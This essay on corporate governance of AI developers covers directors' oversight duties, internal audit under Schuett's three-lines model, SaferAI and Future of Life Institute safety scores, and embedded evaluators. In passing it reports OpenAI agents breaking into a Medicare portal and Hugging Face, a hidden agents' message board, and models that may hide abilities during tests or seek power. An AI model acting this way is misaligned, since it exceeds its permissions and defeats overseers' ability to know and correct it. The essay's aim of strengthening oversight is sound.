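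### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. This could help a shareholder in an oversight suit, because a company whose stated purpose includes safe AI can hardly argue that safety was a side issue.

An oversight claim wouldn't help members of the public, because only shareholders can bring one on the company's behalf. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, the patients would need some other legal claim. The company's loss might also be much smaller than the patients', particularly if nobody could prove which model the attacker had used. In that case the directors would face little risk from an oversight suit, even though the failure was very serious.

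Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the nonprofit's mission, so it is a poor guide to how a judge would treat an oversight claim.

### Does the duty change what boards do?

Sceptics think the standard is so hard to breach that it makes little difference. Allen himself called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. A suit against General Motors' directors failed in 2015 even though the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths. GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the shareholders were in effect complaining that it should have had a better one. On this view, a board has little reason to worry about liability once it has set up a committee and scheduled four meetings a year.

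But the duty works mainly through lawyers' advice, long before anyone sues. After *Marchand*, Jones Day told boards in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) to make sure their records showed the priority they gave to critical risks. After *Boeing*, Holland & Knight advised them in *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) to review committee charters and internal reporting. Weil drew attention in *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) to Zurn's statement that a court can reasonably assume that helpful facts missing from a company's documents don't exist. Directors who keep bad news out of the minutes therefore take a risk too, which partly answers the lawyer who would have told Collins to telephone.

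This is evidence of what lawyers advise, and boards may not follow it. But following it makes a difference. The executive in charge of safety at Boeing's largest division first spoke to the board in April 2019, after both crashes. With a standing agenda item on safety, she would probably have done so years earlier.

Minutes could fill up with the kind of good news Blue Bell's directors heard. An AI developer could guard against this by having the head of each model-building unit send the safety committee a signed list of serious findings before every meeting, even if the list is empty. The minutes would show which units had reported nothing. If a finding came out later, the committee could ask whoever signed the empty list what they knew at the time.

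## Internal audit for AI developers: the proposal and the outside scores

Part-time directors can rarely check a signed list of safety findings themselves, so they have to rely on the person who signs it. Many large companies assign such checks to internal audit, an in-house team that works independently of management and reports to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has proposed that AI developers do the same. He divided up the work of managing risk in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), then argued for internal audit specifically in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023).

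### Who would sit in each line

The earlier paper applies the three lines model to AI companies. The people who build and sell products form the first line, those who support and challenge them form the second, and internal audit is the third. The model became popular after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators began recommending it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. The survey left out people who didn't know the model, so the true share was probably lower.

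In the earlier example, a developer's phone division adapts a model from its research laboratory. In Schuett's scheme, the first line starts with the lead researcher in the laboratory and, in the phone division, with whoever leads the AI part of the product, even if most of the product has nothing to do with AI. Above them, responsibility rises to the executives in charge of research and product development. Schuett advises against splitting it between executives because that can dilute it. A company with a chief scientist and a head of phones has already split it, so it would have to write down which of them answers for a model that passes from the laboratory to the phone division.

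The risk management team, led by a chief risk officer, would form the second line together with the legal and compliance staff. Lawyers who make the decision, rather than advise on it, are part of the first line. One risk team would serve both the phone division and the laboratory, so it could notice when a fault in one matched a fault in the other.

Schuett would generally not give second-line duties to technical safety teams, because they rarely see risk management as their job. This is debatable at an AI developer, where safety researchers may be the only people outside the model's own team who understand the tests. A chief risk officer with no safety researchers on staff would depend on explanations from the team that built the model.

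The auditors would cover every unit and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. A large technology company could add an AI team to its existing audit department, while a smaller laboratory could start with one auditor.

Some existing jobs don't fit the scheme neatly. For example, Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's responsible scaling officer belonged to the first line or the second. The board sits outside the lines in this model because the auditors work for it.

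### What an auditor would check

The head of internal audit tells the board how much to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. Schuett suggests that auditors look at how a team chose its tests for dangerous abilities, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They would also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in substance or only completes the formalities.

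He leaves the team's day-to-day work to later research, but the same methods would suit an audit of escalation. An auditor could pick some findings from each unit and check whether each triggered a report when it should have, then compare the engineer's original note with the paper the directors received and count the days between them. At Wells Fargo, comparing a draft presentation with the final version would have exposed the deleted dismissal figure. At OpenAI, an auditor who followed the alert of 27 June 2026 would have discovered that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board.

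This kind of audit avoids the counting problem with severe AI incidents, because findings are much more common than disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one finding in ten goes missing on its way to the board. If an auditor follows 20 randomly chosen findings, the chance of catching at least one loss is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

If only one in twenty goes missing, the chance falls to 64%, and the auditor would have to follow 59 findings to reach 95%. That is a lot of work for one unit, but possible in a year.

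If the auditor picks cases from the company's incident register, it will miss any that nobody registered. It would be better to sample raw material such as test logs, security alerts and employees' internal posts, and then determine which of these should have become reports.

An evaluator tests whether a model can, for instance, break into a well-defended network. An auditor of escalation finds out who learned of the result. A clean audit therefore isn't evidence that a model is safe. The Bing test in India would fail such an audit even though the model seems to have been fairly harmless, and a much more dangerous model could pass if the right people knew about the danger in time and someone with the authority to accept the risk did so.

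Schuett would also like auditors with enough technical skill to test models themselves, for example to see whether a model hides its abilities during tests. That would be valuable, but other people already test models, and hardly anyone checks what happens to the results. A new audit team of two or three people should probably start by checking that.

He also suggests that staff could take concerns to the auditors. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Auditors don't work for the research lead, and they can take the matter to the board without sensitive details leaving the company. He admits that this isn't a typical job for internal audit. Auditors who handle complaints also can't be neutral judges of how well the company handles them, so an outsider would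 have to check that part.

### Does it work?

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, but there is some evidence for internal audit alone. A survey of audit chiefs at 37 multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited units in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The comparison is useful for a company with several units, but it measured managers' impressions, so the audits may have reduced risk or may only have reassured the managers.

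He replies that nobody can run a proper randomised trial on a company's structure, and that companies use the model so differently that their results are hard to compare. He thinks AI developers should ask how to make it effective, not whether it is. This is practical advice, but it makes the model almost impossible to prove wrong, since anyone can blame a failure on poor implementation. A developer with four units could do a little better by starting the audits in two of them, sending mock findings through all four and counting how many reach the board, though four units are a tiny sample.

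False reassurance is also one of the main criticisms of the model in other industries. Schuett quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He accepts that this and other criticisms point to real shortcomings, but doesn't think they discredit the whole model, which has improved over the years. That reply is a bit weak for escalation, where each line could easily assume that another has told the board. A company would still need a rule that names the person who decides whether to tell the board.

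Senior managers can also win the auditors over informally, whatever the organisation chart shows. Schuett regards this as a permanent struggle for any audit team and wants outside auditors as a complement. Auditors in other industries have a reputation for arriving too late. This is a serious problem for AI developers, because OpenAI's agents were back on the internet one day after testing resumed in July. An annual audit is too slow to report urgent findings, so it should test the channel used to report them.

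Few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, and giving both groups AI tools. No established methods exist yet for auditing a frontier developer, and any method could soon be out of date. AI expertise matters least for escalation, since a competent bank auditor could compare two versions of a slide without knowing how a language model works. But the same auditor would need help to judge whether a missing test result was important.

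Audits can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks it plausible that auditors would have found flaws that delayed the release for weeks or months more. He argues that such a delay can be in the company's own interest, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weaker than it seems, because Bard's mistakes weren't a safety problem and internal auditors might well have missed them. A better argument is that checking whether safety reports reach the board needn't delay a release, since auditors can do most of that work between launches.

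### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

When Schuett looked in 2022, big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit departments, but these often neglected AI's risks to society. In the later paper, he wrote that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, does have internal auditors, so he presumably meant a function that covers frontier AI.

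Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Governance makes up a quarter of the total score. For each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored governance, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

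The median governance score was 20%, with Cohere lowest at 7% and Anthropic highest at 49%. No company had a central risk function that coordinated all its AI risk work. NVIDIA came closest, scoring 50% for mentioning risk management teams with the authority to intervene. Nine companies scored zero on this measure. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit.

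These are the scores for the companies whose arrangements matter most here.

| Company | Governance overall | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee | Risk reports to senior managers and board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
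| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 25% |

A company that copied the best published practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, 55 points above the median. In the study's other three areas, the gap is 22 to 33 points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may lag because companies haven't adopted practices that banks and airlines already use, while the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If that is right, a developer could improve fastest in governance.

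### What a score can show

A zero for internal audit means that a company's safety framework gives internal auditors no role in AI risk, though the company may still employ some. Microsoft got the highest score, 50%, mainly for stating that its framework is subject to the company's usual governance procedures, including internal audit. Internal audit makes up a tenth of the governance score, so OpenAI could raise its governance score from 35% to 40% without hiring anyone if it added a similar sentence and received the same mark.

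Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what companies promise, without judging whether the promised process is good or whether the company follows it. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document it had committed to publish. A careful company may therefore score lower than a careless one with a longer policy.

The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also co-wrote the study. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which has the second-highest governance score, at 38%. The study discloses this and includes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a score can work out their own. Another group might reasonably give more weight to internal audit, or less to how a company describes its risk culture.

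Some of the scores are also out of date. The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the rewrite that introduced Risk Reports and outside reviews of them. Meta has since replaced its framework with one that includes an internal governance function. These changes could raise the two companies' scores, even if the reviewers turned out to have little influence.

The study is still useful because employees can point to a published promise, which can be legally enforceable in California. The scores are good evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to, but not of how the company responds in practice when a test goes wrong.

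### The index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more kinds of evidence: public documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a company questionnaire. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gathered material on nine companies under 37 headings. Five of the companies answered the questionnaire. Seven experts then gave grades from A to F. They had no fixed weights, so one expert could give most weight to whistleblowers and another to company structure.

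Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. Microsoft wasn't included. The governance grade covers company structure and whistleblowing, while the safety frameworks grade covers audit and decision-making.

The written criticisms are more useful than the grades. Reviewers objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group and that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment. They found no internal or external audit mechanism at Google DeepMind, and the Future of Life Institute wrote that it was unclear which body there could halt a release independently of the executives. Even the best whistleblowing policies scored at or near zero on some later parts of the process, such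 as standards for investigating a complaint. That is a reason to let auditors receive complaints, since investigation is part of their job.

The index is not independent confirmation of the twelve-company study. The Future of Life Institute's own panel graded the safety frameworks, but the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence for those grades. If SaferAI overlooked something about audit, the panel may have too.

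The leading companies' scores have barely changed since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. Such small differences mean little, because the index has since added a panel member and two headings. Meta's rise from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 are more likely to reflect real changes, at least in what the companies publish.

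The July edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, so its grades don't reflect how OpenAI handled either break-in. eWEEK repeated the grades unchanged on 9 August in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and warned that they don't certify how safely any model performs.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

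A developer without internal auditors could rely on outsiders instead, and several companies already do so to some extent. Schuett sees three disadvantages: outsiders may lack context, the company may not want to show them sensitive research, and they usually see the company only at one point in time. For example, a yearly audit in March might find every procedure in order and miss a message board that appears in May.

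Outside evaluators also depend on the company that gives them access. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers. At OpenAI, some external testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and all twelve scored zero. A company could therefore edit an evaluator's report of a worrying result before any director reads it.

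An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for a long period, with access to its systems and staff. This would address two of the three disadvantages, because the evaluator would learn the context and observe the company over months instead of at a single point. The evaluator might also hear about problems that nobody had written down. METR and Redwood Research briefly had this kind of access at OpenAI, but only after the Hugging Face attack.

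Embedding evaluators could make the remaining problem worse. An evaluator who needs a desk, a login and the research team's goodwill has reasons to avoid conflict, just as an internal auditor does. Embedded evaluators may also focus on testing the models, for example for sabotage, without checking whether the results reach the board.

The reporting line matters more than the evaluator's employer. If an embedded evaluator reports to the head of safety, the directors still receive only what the head of safety passes on, so the company gains a good tester without a new escalation route. The evaluator becomes a second route only if a committee of outside directors receives the reports at the same time as management. That committee should also be the only body that can end the arrangement early, because a manager who can cancel the evaluator's access can keep findings from the board without editing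 the reports.

An internal audit team could help here because Schuett proposes letting it commission outside audits. The internal auditors would choose and pay the evaluators and report their results to the directors, so the team that built the model would have no influence over the evaluators. The internal team that the White House accord calls for could become this audit team, as long as it doesn't report to the executives whose controls it checks.

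When several groups report to the board, directors could receive more reports than they can read. Schuett recommends that the groups use the same terms and combine their reports where appropriate. Common terms would help, but someone has to edit a combined report, and editing tends to remove disagreements. Directors could receive one summary of routine matters and still get each group's serious findings separately.
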